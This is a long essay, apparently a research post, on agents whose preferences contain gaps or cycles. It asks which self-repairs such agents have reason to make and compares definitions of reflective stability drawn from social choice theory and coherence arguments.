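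The original contract is special because it keeps the chance of anchovy constant, so both people gain whatever their exact utilities are, as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. That is a reason to think the contract is safe, but it doesn't show that the others are worse. Equal gains aren't a reason to choose it either. Doubling all of David's utilities wouldn't change his preferences, but equal gains would then require a contract in which David always gives way and John does so only 80% of the time. To call one division of the gains fair, the pair would have to compare David's utilities with John's, which they can't do from their preferences alone.

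The unanimity agent faces the same difficulty with its criteria. Leaving out ties, there are twelve complete rankings of A, B, C and A− that keep its one preference, A over A−. Six put A first, three put B first and three put C first. If all four successors are available, adopting a ranking with B at the top amounts to deciding to become B. The agent doesn't rank that against becoming A or C, so in choosing a ranking it runs into the gap it was trying to fill.

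## Can a cyclic agent find a reason to repair itself, and which repair?

An agent can fill a gap in its preferences and keep all the preferences it already has. But if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any successor without this cycle must lack at least one of those three preferences.

The usual reason for giving up cyclic preferences is that they lead to losses. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, holds that such arguments do imply a pressure on AI systems to pursue certain outcomes consistently. But Grace has also asked whether an incoherent agent, one whose preferences conflict, has any more reason to become coherent than to become less so. When the majority agent goes from A to C to B to A−, an observer sees a loss, but the agent can describe the same series as three improvements. Why should it reform because of the loss and ignore the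 improvements?

### An apple worth one dollar and two dollars

In Grace's example, an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If it has one apple, it can sell it for $2 and buy two apples for $1 each. It can also sell two apples for $1 each and buy one for $2. Since it is indifferent to every trade, it seems to value one apple and two apples equally. More trades of this kind make four apples worth the same to it as two, or as one apple and $2.

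The problem spreads to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple when an apple is priced at $2 and two apples when an apple is priced at $1. An agent that trades everything for dollars is then implicitly indifferent between all its possible situations. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. Such an agent can equally well conclude that becoming coherent would be better or that it would be worse.

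The trades don't establish the indifference, because combining several indifferences into one requires transitivity, which this agent violates. If someone offers it a straight choice between $1 and $2, it may still strictly prefer $2. The example shows that trades can lead the agent to any outcome, but the agent can still have definite preferences among those outcomes. Similarly, the majority agent's swaps can turn it into any of the four successors, yet it strictly prefers A to A−. Grace herself notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and that they seem to become more coherent over time.

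A weaker form of the challenge remains, because the majority agent prefers to avoid the overall loss but also prefers each step that leads to it, and it needs a reason to favor the first preference over the others. Philosophers face a similar problem about beliefs. Daoust (2020) reports that John Broome is convinced that requirements of consistency bind us but can't find a satisfactory argument for this, while Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be consistent.

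### Do the replies assume a preference outside the cycle?

One reply appeals to a standing preference for not losing resources. Suppose someone has won five lovely plates. They prefer a set with those five and ten ugly ones, because it has more plates. They prefer five ordinary plates to the mixed set, because the average quality is higher, and they prefer the five lovely plates to the ordinary ones for the same reason. If each swap costs 25 cents, they will soon notice that they are back to the original plates with less money.

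This preference for money is outside the cycle and may be too weak to break the cycle. In an essay on whether people who reject objective moral truth should still want consistent values, Carlsmith asks what happens if someone cares more about each of the conflicting preferences than about an extra dollar. An agent that can edit its preferences could also stop minding the fee and keep the cycle.

The majority agent's preference against loss is its preference for A over A−. This belongs to a cycle of four preferences, since the agent also prefers A− to B, B to C and C to A. As Thoma argued about money pumps, the preferences alone don't show which one to protect. The reply therefore works only for an agent that also consults the criteria behind its preferences, all three of which favor A over A−.

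Others see repair as an improvement for all of an agent's preferences at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares a creature that values a red ball at 12 blue balls with one that values them inconsistently. It describes the two as very similar, except that the first is a little less wasteful. This is persuasive for balls, since both creatures presumably want more of them. Carlsmith objects that a preference for A over B only concerns a choice between those two, and doesn't imply wanting as much "A-ness" as possible.

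The majority agent's criteria have more structure than that, since each ranks all four successors. If the agent would otherwise end up as A−, a repair that leads to A is better by every criterion. A repair that leads to B or C isn't, because criterion 1 ranks A− above both. So the criteria unanimously support one repair. But if the agent starts as A and is offered C and then B−, it accepts both and ends up as B−. Only B is then better by every criterion, because criterion 2 ranks B− above A and C, so whoever makes the offers determines which repair has unanimous support.

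A third reply is that incoherence may be confined to one part of an agent's preferences. Someone who never trades sacred values for money can have incoherent preferences about sacred values and still manage their finances sensibly. In the apple example, the incoherence spreads to bread only because the agent trades both apples and bread for dollars.

An agent can use its orderly preferences to judge its cyclic ones. Suppose each self-modification has a 1% chance of producing a successor that crashes permanently, which all three criteria rank last. If offers are random, the majority agent changes itself at 13 of every 30 offers, so it crashes after about 230 offers on average. A successor with an orderly ranking of A, B, C and A− needs at most three changes before it stops. Every criterion therefore favours repair, whichever of the four the successor would become. The risk of crashing is a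 much stronger reason for repair than the fee for swapping plates, but it depends entirely on the agent's preference for not crashing, which isn't part of any cycle.

Carlsmith also offers an argument that doesn't involve losses. Suppose one gamble gives A or B with equal probability, and another gives A− or C with equal probability. The first seems better because the agent prefers A to A− and B to C, but the second also seems better because the agent prefers A− to B and C to A. Carlsmith's own example uses four kinds of fruit, and he admits that he hasn't stated the underlying principle correctly. The majority agent can avoid the contradiction by averaging the strengths of all four comparisons, which favours the first gamble by 0.5. It then has to reject the idea that a gamble is better whenever each of its prizes can be paired with a prize from the other gamble that the agent likes less.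 That idea gives an agent a reason to repair the cycle only if the agent already accepts it.

### Three repairs and the same circle

Reversing one preference in the circle is enough to put A, B and C in order. There are three ways to do this.

| Preference reversed | New ranking | First choice | Also reversed if A− is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A | C over A− |
| A over B | B, C, A | B | A− over B |
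| B over C | C, A, B | C | nothing |

Each new ranking is that of a single criterion. Suppose the repaired successor will be free to become whichever option it ranks first. The majority agent judges repairs by what they lead to, so it prefers the repair that leads to A over the one that leads to B, the one that leads to B over the one that leads to C, and the one that leads to C over the one that leads to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent can't choose a repair, just as it couldn't choose a successor.

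If the agent can also choose to make no repair, and this would lead to A−, it has four options. It prefers a repair that leads to A or C to making no repair, but it prefers making no repair to a repair that leads to B. Its preferences among these options match its preferences among A, B, C and A−, so the uncovered set includes all three repairs and excludes making no repair. An agent that uses this rule has a reason to repair itself, but the rule doesn't settle which repair it should make.

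The agent's preferences among the repairs are cyclic only if its successor will have all three options. If B will never be available, the repairs that rank B or C first both lead the successor to choose C, and the agent prefers either of them to the repair that ranks A first. But without B, the agent has only its preference between C and A, which contains no cycle, so it has nothing to repair.

Choosing the repair that changes the fewest preferences isn't a neutral solution, because the result depends on which inferior copy is available, as it does with counting wins. With A− on the list, the repair headed by C wins, because it requires one reversal and the others require two. If B− replaces A−, the repair headed by A wins. The agent could also give up its weakest preference. If the strengths are 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for C over A, it would then choose the repair headed by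 B, which is also the successor with the largest share in the maximal lottery. But the agent would have to care about preserving its stronger preferences, which is not among its criteria.

Each repair also has a drawback. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers an agent with this same cycle that builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, but the original agent would see the payment as worse than pointless, since it prefers C. This assumes that the agent cares about the results regardless of who brings them about. Carlsmith writes that there are "lots of different coherent agents you could become". All of them would want the extra money, but the agent isn't yet any of them. He adds that flipping a coin would make the choice less arbitrary but wouldn't remove the drawback.

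### The unlosing agent

The majority agent might avoid losses without adopting a new ranking. Armstrong (2015) argues in *Closest stable alternative preferences* that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is under pressure to become one that does, or at least to behave like one. This pressure increases with how often the agent is likely to face money pumps. He describes two ways an idealised agent could respond.

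The first is to become an "unlosing" agent, which keeps a record of its decisions and follows its existing preferences unless that would lead to a pointless loss, meaning one with no benefit or chance of benefit. Suppose an unlosing version of the majority agent starts as A and is offered C, B and A− in turn. It accepts C and B but refuses A−. The move from A to B isn't a pointless loss, because criterion 2 ranks B above A.

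After enough choices, such an agent would behave much like a utility maximiser. Here, its record contains C over A and B over C, which fit the ranking B, C, A. If it had started as B and accepted A and then C, its record would fit C, A, B. If it had started as C and accepted B and then A, its record would fit A, B, C. The order of offers therefore determines the repair. Armstrong accepts that something outside the preferences has to break the cycle, and replies that designers who choose a utility function in advance also rely on accidents such as their moods. This reply is fair if the aim is to avoid losses, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to choose one repair over another.

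The unlosing rule can also act too late. Suppose the agent receives A, B or C with equal probability and can then pay $1 to switch to something it prefers, and $1 to switch again. If it starts with A, it pays to get C and then pays to get B. The rule allows both payments because the agent hasn't completed a circle. But, as with switching after the die roll, it is still equally likely to end up with A, B or C, and it is $2 poorer. Before the draw, it would have preferred to keep the money. A version of the rule that looks ahead could stop the switching earlier, but it would have to choose where to break the circle without past offers to determine the choice.

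The majority agent may not want to adopt the unlosing rule. If it expects offers of C, B and A−, it would end up with B under the rule and with A− if it continued as before. It prefers A− to B by criteria 1 and 3, so by its own preferences it should refuse the rule that would protect it. This seems the clearest case in which Grace's challenge succeeds. The agent could accept the stricter memory-based rule for committees, because that rule would stop it at C, which it prefers to A−.

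Armstrong's second proposal is an "ultra choice", a single choice among all possible policies, each specifying what the agent would do in every situation. If a policy only has to specify whether each of the four forms accepts each of the other three, it consists of 12 yes-or-no answers, so there are 4,096 possible policies. Choosing one prevents conflicts between earlier and later decisions. But if the agent knows what offers are coming, every policy leads to A, B, C or A−, so the agent ranks the policies in a circle, just as it ranked the four plans open to a resolute agent.

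### Preferences about preferences

Real agents can't remember everything or foresee every result of a policy. Armstrong says that what they do instead is determined by "some sort of meta-preferences", not directly by their preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about what preferences to have or how to choose. One agent might make a rough ultra choice. Another might build up a record until it became too long to consult, and then replace it with a utility function that fitted it. He adds that limits on memory, computing power and foresight could lead to different stable preferences, and that an agent that roughly maximises one utility function might come to maximise another.

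Meta-preferences don't help if the agent judges repairs only by the successors they lead to. Moving up another level, to choose among methods for choosing a repair, doesn't help either. Each method leads to a repair and each repair leads to a successor, so the agent's preferences over methods form the same cycle. Adding any number of levels gives the agent no new information.

A meta-preference can break the circle if it concerns something else, such as how much memory a ranking takes. Suppose we name each of the three repairs after the option it puts first, and the agent adds economy of memory as a fourth criterion, which ranks them C, A, B. C now beats A by three criteria to one, A beats B by three to one, and B and C tie at two each. C is the only repair that no other beats, so the agent should choose it. This is a genuine verdict, but it comes from a new value, and the agent has to accept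 that saving memory should decide what it becomes.

Meta-preferences end the regress only if they are free of cycles, and an agent with several could also end up with a new cycle. For example, if it cares about memory, speed and ease of testing, and the repairs rank in a different order on each, then preferring whichever repair is better on most of these criteria may produce a cycle among the repairs.

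The agent could also value coherence for its own sake. Carlsmith doubts that such an abstract preference would outweigh concrete concerns such as suffering and death, and points out that the agent would still have to decide how much coherence is worth. Even if the agent values coherence highly, all three repairs are equally coherent, so this preference would favour repair over no repair but would not favour any one repair over the others.

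### Does exploitation make coherence likely?

An agent might become coherent without having a reason to, because developers or competition remove incoherent systems. Bales examines the argument that sophisticated AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers because they would otherwise be open to money pumps. He agrees that developers will work hard to make such systems capable, but doubts that this will make them fully coherent.

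One of Bales's examples is company boards, which face fierce competition. Many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles just as the majority agent's criteria do. Presumably the cycles cause few problems in practice, or voting has other benefits. Bales offers this only as suggestive evidence. Outsiders can't read board members' minds but may be able to read a program's code, and he leaves open whether that would make exploitation more likely.

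His main argument weighs the benefits of coherence against its drawbacks. A money pump that nobody runs does no harm. To run one deliberately, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to offer. Coherent preferences also give no protection against fraud, threats or better-informed traders. The work of making a system coherent could instead go into improving its other skills, and exact expected-utility maximisation can require too much computation.

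The majority agent's margins make it possible to calculate when one repair is worthwhile. Suppose the agent is A. With probability *q*, it will receive offers of C, B and A−, and otherwise only an offer of C. Without a repair, it becomes A− in the first case and C in the second. With the repair headed by A, it stays as A in both. The strength of its preference for this repair is

3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1

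so the repair is worthwhile only if the chance of the full series is above 25%. The repair headed by C makes the agent C in both cases, which it prefers to no repair whenever *q* is above zero. Bales is right that repair has costs, but an agent can reduce them by giving up a preference that it rarely expects to act on.

Bales also raises two problems with the wider argument. First, nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity, one of the conditions for expected utility. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of a terrible result, but that agent isn't guaranteed to end up worse off. Second, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value each item most at the moment of buying it. We therefore learn little from the prediction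 that AI systems will be coherent unless we also know roughly what they value.

He ends with the weaker prediction that exploitation will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they often meet and where others could exploit them. *Agency and Coherence* gives a reason to expect a stronger push once coherent agents are common, because they will actively look for ways to exploit an incoherent agent, whereas a lifeless environment traps one only by chance. This seems right for an agent that trades with many others, and less relevant to one that works alone. But the push doesn't favour any of the three repairs, because a successor is equally safe from a pump that depends on the cycle whether it ranks A, B or C first.

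## Can reflective stability be defined without a utility function?

Any of the three repairs would give the majority agent an orderly ranking, which its successor would have no reason to change. The agent might also count as stable without a repair, and so might an agent that leaves the gaps in its preferences unfilled. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues can't settle whether these agents are stable, because it defines stability in terms of a utility function. A definition that covers them has to use their preferences or their choice rules.

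The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it can approve of building an agent like itself, and reflectively stable if it approves of building *only* agents like itself. An agent has either property only with respect to a particular feature, so it may be stable in its goals but not in the speed of its code.

His example of the difference is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose a satisficer wants at least 100 paperclips. It approves of a successor with the same threshold, so it is consistent. But it isn't stable, because it also approves of a successor that makes as many paperclips as possible, which would be more than 100. A paperclip maximiser is both consistent and stable, since it ordinarily approves only of other paperclip maximisers.

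For an agent without a utility function, "approve" needs a definition. Suppose an agent approves of a successor if it doesn't prefer any other available successor to that one. Suppose also that every successor inherits the three criteria and the way of combining them. If the unanimity agent is currently B, it approves of B but also of A and C, so it resembles the satisficer. The majority agent approves of none of the four successors, including its present form, so it isn't even consistent.

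There are several ways to define stability without a utility function. A useful definition should classify at least one agent as stable, but preferably not too many, and should exclude A−.

### No better successor

Under the simplest definition, an agent is stable if it prefers no available successor to itself. For an agent with a utility function, the stable forms are those with the highest utility. The unanimity agent's stable forms are A, B and C, and the majority agent has none.

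Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use almost the same definition. In their terms, one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. A property "tiles" if the agent's earlier selves trust its later selves. They note that trust depends on which modifications are possible. For example, the majority agent would be stable as A if C weren't available, and as C if B weren't.

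Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a whole policy at once by expected utility. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. Every policy that involves rewriting then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. So the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to all the others.

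This argument requires only that the agent be indifferent between policies with the same behaviour, so it also works for the majority agent, but it establishes much less there. For the utility maximiser, it shows that one of the best policies involves no rewriting. The majority agent has no best policy, so the argument shows only that the agent could go round its cycle without editing its code.

The unanimity agent has several stable forms. This isn't a defect by itself, since agents with utility functions can also be stable with many different goals. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed and knows he would then kill them. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to stop wanting paperclips. Each endorses its own goals, so becoming more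 intelligent won't correct them in the way it might correct a mistaken belief about physics.

But Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser also reject each other, whereas A, B and C don't. The unanimity agent could go from A to B and then to A− without acting against a preference at either step. This definition therefore guarantees that the agent has no reason to leave its present form, but not that it will stay, which makes it closer to Yudkowsky's consistency than to his stability.

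### Stable sets

Another approach is to look for a set of successors that the agent never leaves, even if it moves around inside the set. Such a set always exists, because the full list qualifies. For the majority agent, the smallest such set is the top cycle, which contains all four successors. If the unanimity agent accepts only improvements, A, B and C each form such a set alone. If it accepts anything that isn't worse, the full list is the only such set.

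John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a more demanding kind of stable set. No member may beat another, and each option outside the set must be beaten by at least one member. Muto calls these conditions internal and external stability. The unanimity agent has exactly one such set, {A, B, C}. None of the three beats another, and A beats A−.

The majority agent has no stable set. It has a strict preference between any two successors, so a set with two or more members would violate internal stability. If a set had only one member, that successor would have to beat the other three, and no successor does.

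Some agents with cyclic preferences do have stable sets. Suppose an agent has four criteria, which rank successors W, X, Y and Z in the orders WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY, and prefers one successor to another if at least three criteria rank it higher. The agent prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, but doesn't rank W against Y or X against Z. The set of W and Y is stable because W beats X and Y beats Z. The set of X and Z is also stable, because X beats Y and Z beats W.

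The same example with five successors, five criteria and a threshold of four has no stable set. Each successor loses to exactly one other, so it must be in the set exactly when that other is not. Membership must therefore alternate around the cycle, which is impossible with an odd number of successors. An agent's stability would then depend on whether its cycle has four members or five, which is hard to believe.

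Even an agent with an orderly ranking can lack a stable set if its list of possible successors is infinite. If every successor can be improved, no single successor beats all the rest, and any set containing two successors that aren't tied violates internal stability. *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (2026) studies stable sets for infinite lists. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2024), in *A topological characterization of the existence of w-stable sets*, do the same for a variant designed so that a solution exists more often.

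*A note on generalized stable sets* (van Deemen, 1991) gives an earlier variant that handles cycles by counting chains of wins as well as direct wins. A chain of wins leads from any of the majority agent's successors to every other, so the agent has four stable sets, each with a single member, and one of them contains only A−. The variant ensures that a stable set exists, but it doesn't rule out any of this agent's successors.

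*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) offers a better result by requiring the chosen set as a whole to be consistent across menus. One requirement is roughly that removing rejected options must not change the chosen set. The paper shows that two well-known rules satisfy its definition of self-stability. One chooses the minimal covering set, the smallest set such that any outside option would be covered if it were added. For the majority agent, this set is A, B and C, because A covers A−. Removing A− does not change the set.

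The minimal covering set always excludes A− here and uses only pairwise preferences. But an agent that is B and compares itself only with A− will still leave the set. To stay in the set, it has to choose from the whole list rather than from the latest pair.

### Stable lotteries and stable plans

A maximal lottery gives the majority agent a single stable result, the die roll between A, B and C. But the agent is indifferent between rolling and becoming A, so even before the roll it has the same weakness as a satisficer. If it accepts any replacement that is no worse, it may give up the die roll for A and then give up A for C.

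The unanimity agent has no maximal lottery in the strict sense, because no lottery is at least as good as A, B and C by all three criteria. A weaker definition requires only that the agent prefer no other lottery to a maximal one. Suppose an option scores 3, 2, 1 or 0 points on each criterion for ranking first, second, third or fourth. Then every lottery that gives A− no chance is maximal in the weaker sense, because shifting probability among A, B and C cannot raise one criterion's expected score without lowering another's.

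We could also call a plan stable if the agent never prefers another available plan, either at the start or later. If the majority agent can reach all of A, B and C, it has no stable plan, because whichever plan it chooses, another leads to something it prefers. For a unanimity agent that starts as A, any plan that ends with A, B or C is stable. A plan that ends with A− isn't, because at the start the agent prefers staying A to becoming A−.

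If we ignore plans that the agent wouldn't carry out, backward induction gives the majority agent a single answer in any finite series of two-way choices. But in the upfront money pump that answer is A−, so the definition excludes successors it should allow.

A successor that can't install updates will also never abandon its plan, so defining stability as never abandoning a plan would make it too easy to achieve. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem because it concerns agents that can choose what to build.

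### Rules that choose themselves

Reflective stability might instead be defined in terms of the agent's choice rule. An agent could count as stable if, when it used that rule to choose among choice rules, it chose the one it already had.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, studies this idea for groups. A social choice function takes everyone's ranking of the options and returns one option. If people know what each function would return, they can rank the functions by their results. A function is self-selective if it returns itself when the group uses it to choose between itself and rival functions. It is universally self-selective if this holds for all options, rankings and rival functions.

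A unanimous function chooses any option that everyone ranks first, and a neutral function ignores the options' names. The theorem is that a function with both properties is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one person's ranking always decides the result.

Koray also shows that one of these functions is universally self-selective if and only if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and is strategy-proof (nobody can gain by misreporting a ranking). The result also holds with monotonicity in place of strategy-proofness. Monotonicity requires a winning option to keep winning when rankings change, as long as it doesn't fall behind any other option in anyone's ranking.

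A reasonable rule can fail by leading an agent to replace it. Suppose an agent with the three criteria chooses the successor that wins every majority comparison, and follows criterion 1 if no successor does. Among A, B and C, the majority comparisons form a cycle, so the agent follows criterion 1 and chooses A. If it then chooses between this rule and two others, one that leads to B and one that leads to C, the criteria rank the rules as they rank the results. The agent again finds a cycle, follows criterion 1 and keeps its rule. But if the only rival is the rule that leads to C, two of the three criteria prefer the rival, so the agent replaces its rule.

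The same thing happens to any rule that follows the majority when there are only two options. Whichever of the four successors the rule chooses, some other successor beats it, so a rival rule that chooses that successor will win a two-way contest.

*Self-selective social choice functions* says that a rule that doesn't choose itself rejects itself by its own rationale, and considers a constitution that removes inefficient rules from the list of rivals. *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain* (Koray and Unel, 2003) instead limits the list to rules that use only each person's first choice. Neither restriction would help here, because "follow criterion 1", "follow criterion 2" and "follow criterion 3" are all efficient, use only first choices, and lead to A, B and C respectively. Any efficient rule that follows the majority in two-way contests will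 therefore lose to one of them.

Koray's theorem restricts a single agent less than a society. It requires a rule to select itself for every possible set of rankings, but an agent has only one set of criteria, so a non-dictatorial rule might still select itself in that case. Dictatorship is also less objectionable in an agent, because letting one criterion decide gives the agent an ordinary ranking and doesn't deny other people a say. But adopting such a ranking amounts to making one of the three repairs, and the majority agent ranks the repairs in a circle.

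A rule that returns a maximal lottery can always select itself if the agent compares lotteries by adding up margins, because the agent then prefers no rival rule's result to the maximal lottery. Koray's theorem, which covers only functions that return a single option, doesn't exclude this rule. The unanimity agent doesn't need a lottery. It allows any rule that leads to A, B or C, so its own rule rejects neither itself nor its rivals.

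### Constitutions that survive their own rules

A rule might count as stable if no alternative defeats it, even if it wouldn't be chosen from scratch. This weaker test, which Barberà and Jackson use in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), gives the existing rule an advantage.

In their model, *n* voters choose between the status quo and a change. Under rule *s*, the change passes if at least *s* voters support it. Voters rank the rules when each knows only the probability that they will want the change, and they prefer rules that give them a better chance of getting the result they want. Rule *s* is self-stable if, for every other rule *s*′, fewer than *s* voters prefer *s*′ to *s*.

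If an odd number of voters are all equally likely to want change, majority rule is the only self-stable rule, even if that likelihood is very low. Whatever the final split, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller one, so they all want the larger group to win.

When voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, whose probabilities of wanting change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. The first three voters prefer rule 2, the fourth prefers rule 3 and the fifth prefers rule 4.

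| Current rule | Who wants to change it | Votes needed | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | voters 4 and 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | voters 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | all five | 5 | 4 |

This society can switch between rules 2 and 3 forever. The cycle arises even though every voter has an orderly ranking of the rules.

A constitution can prevent this by using one rule for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. Such a constitution is a pair (*s*, *S*), where *s* is the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision and *S* is the number needed for an amendment. It is self-stable if, for every *s*′, fewer than *S* voters prefer *s*′ to *s*. Barberà and Jackson prove that every society has a self-stable constitution. For example, majority rule for ordinary decisions with unanimity for amendments is always self-stable. A low threshold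 for amendments can let voters overturn the ordinary rule. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote for school bonds but allowed voters to change that requirement by a simple majority. That year, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%.

They also prove that an amendment threshold of a majority or more is enough if *s* is the median voter's favourite rule. This result doesn't carry over to the three criteria, because it depends on single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. With three options, the middle one can then never come last. But A, B and C each come last on one criterion, so none can go in the middle.

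Unanimity for amendments does carry over to the majority agent, which could keep majority rule for ordinary decisions but change itself only if all three criteria approve. It would then be stable as A, B or C, and would still replace A− with A. Removing the unanimity rule would also require the approval of all three criteria.

But the agent may not want to adopt the safeguard. If the agent is A, adopting the safeguard means staying A. By majority rule, it will agree to this if it otherwise expects to become B or A−, but not if it expects to become C. Barberà and Jackson say they aren't identifying the best constitutions, only those that can last. Similarly, the safeguard would keep the agent as B as reliably as it would keep it as A.

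### How the definitions compare

| What must be stable | Majority agent | Unanimity agent |
|---|---|---|
| A form to which the agent prefers no other | none | A, B or C |
| A smallest set that improvements never leave | all four together | A, B or C alone |
| A von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set | none | A, B and C together |
| A minimal covering set | A, B and C together | not defined by gaps alone |
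| A maximal lottery | one third each on A, B and C | none |
| A plan the agent never prefers to replace | none | any plan that ends with A, B or C |
| A rule that selects itself | none that follows pairwise majorities, unless it can randomise | any rule that leads to A, B or C |
| A form that only a unanimous vote can replace | A, B or C | A, B or C |

Defining stability for an agent with gaps in its preferences isn't especially difficult. Almost every definition permits A, B and C and excludes A−. None of them singles out one successor, which is consistent with the agent's own preferences.

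When an agent's preferences form a cycle, no option in the cycle is stable under definitions that only require that no better option exists, while every option in it is stable under definitions that follow chains of improvements. The other definitions give a useful answer by adding something to the pairwise preferences. The minimal covering set requires the agent to consider the whole list of options, the maximal lottery requires strengths of preference, and the unanimity safeguard favors the agent's present form. The minimal covering set adds the least, but an agent that uses it has to refuse offers it prefers.

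### Does stability require a utility function?

A stronger definition might exclude both kinds of agent. The post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* gives a mathematical proof that starts from stability and derives a utility function, the reverse of what Everitt and colleagues did.

The post defines a scenario as an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action. A consequentialist is an agent whose choice depends only on this list. Any rule for choosing from the list counts, including always taking the same action or picking the action with an expected value closest to 12.

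The post defines stability using the example of a leader who appoints a successor before knowing which scenario the successor will face. The scenario is then drawn at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the appointment. A candidate is like-minded if they would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever a like-minded candidate is available, the leader's choice gives each outcome the same overall probability as appointing that candidate would.

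The theorem is that a consequentialist is stable in all such situations if and only if it maximises expected utility. The post's definition of maximising includes a fixed series of further utility functions to break ties, so the agent always selects one result.

Two situations are enough to show why a cycle is impossible. Suppose the leader chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Each situation has two equally likely scenarios and two candidates, one who makes the same choices as the leader and a rival who makes the opposite ones.

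| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Like-minded candidate | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | A or B | B or C | half A, half B | half B, half C |
| Second situation | C or A | B for certain | half B, half C | half A, half B |

The leader chooses between the same two lotteries in both situations, and we can list them in the same order. A consequentialist must therefore make the same choice both times, but stability requires it to choose "half A, half B" in the first situation and "half B, half C" in the second.

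If the majority agent adds up equal margins, it prefers "half A, half B" by 0.25. So in the second situation it appoints the rival, who will choose A over C, although the agent itself would choose C. We can construct a similar situation for each of the other two preferences in the cycle. So for every preference in its cycle, the majority agent sometimes wants a successor that lacks that preference.

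The general proof considers every shift of probability between outcomes that the leader could have made but didn't. Stability ensures that no two of these shifts are exact opposites, even after averaging, so a flat boundary separates all the shifts from their opposites. The direction perpendicular to this boundary gives the utilities.

The theorem also excludes an agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap in its preferences. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios, both a choice between A and B. A like-minded successor gives A half the time, while a rival who always takes A in one scenario and tosses a coin in the other gives A three quarters of the time. If one scenario is instead A for certain, a like-minded successor gives A three quarters of the time, while a rival who takes B when possible gives A half the time. The leader faces the same two lotteries in both cases, but stability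 requires opposite choices between them. The same reasoning rules out an agent that chooses by maximal lottery.

Consequentialism is the premise that causes the problem. Without it, an agent could follow the rule "appoint a candidate who thinks as I do", which satisfies the definition of stability whatever the agent's preferences are. This rule violates consequentialism because it uses information about the candidates that isn't in the lotteries. Petersen's rule for agents with gaps also violates it, because that rule depends on which options were open earlier. An agent with gaps can satisfy both premises if it always resolves the gaps in line with a single utility function, but then an observer couldn't detect them.

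The post accepts this consequence. It treats only actual choices as real and says there is no such thing as indifference when an agent acts. It therefore sides with Wentworth in his dispute with Petersen. If preferences instead determine which choices are permissible, the theorem shows only that a stable consequentialist must *choose* as if it had a utility function, not that it has preferences where it appeared to have gaps.

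The theorem has the advantage of not relying on losses, unlike the more familiar argument that *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* traces through McClennen, Cubitt and Gustafsson. An agent that enjoys travelling in circles can deny that it has lost anything. That reply doesn't work against the theorem, but the agent can still deny that it should always want a like-minded successor.

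Whether consequentialism is plausible depends on what counts as an outcome. Someone may want to climb a mountain for the sake of climbing, not only to reach the top. If the outcomes leave out the climbing, this person isn't a consequentialist. If they include it, some of the theorem's scenarios become impossible, since staying at home can't result in having climbed the mountain. The proof then doesn't apply, because it needs every list of lotteries to be a possible scenario.

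The same is true of an agent that cares about having kept to a plan or about being succeeded by a copy of itself. It can keep its cyclic preferences and still be stable. But it then values something besides what its successors will do, and the majority agent's three criteria include nothing like that.

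## What settles the choice when preferences do not?

The unanimity agent may become A, B or C, and its preferences don't favour any one of the three. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* that orthodox decision theory offers such an agent no advice. But the agent will end up as something, even if it does nothing. The table lists five things that could decide the outcome when all four successors are available.

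| What decides | What the unanimity agent becomes |
|---|---|
| Its present form | A if it starts as A or A−, otherwise whatever it already is |
| The order of its search, if it keeps the first candidate unless a later one is better | B if B comes up first, C if C does, otherwise A |
| A fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order | A |
| A random number | A, B or C, with equal chances |
| The criterion it happens to be attending to | A for criterion 1, B for criterion 2, C for criterion 3 |

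None of these produces A− in a single choice from the full list. Over a series of choices, some of them can.

### Keeping the status quo

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) gives the status quo a role in choice. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley's decision maker has a set of probability distributions and prefers one gamble to another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them. Bewley adds the inertia assumption, that people accept a new option only if they prefer it to the status quo.

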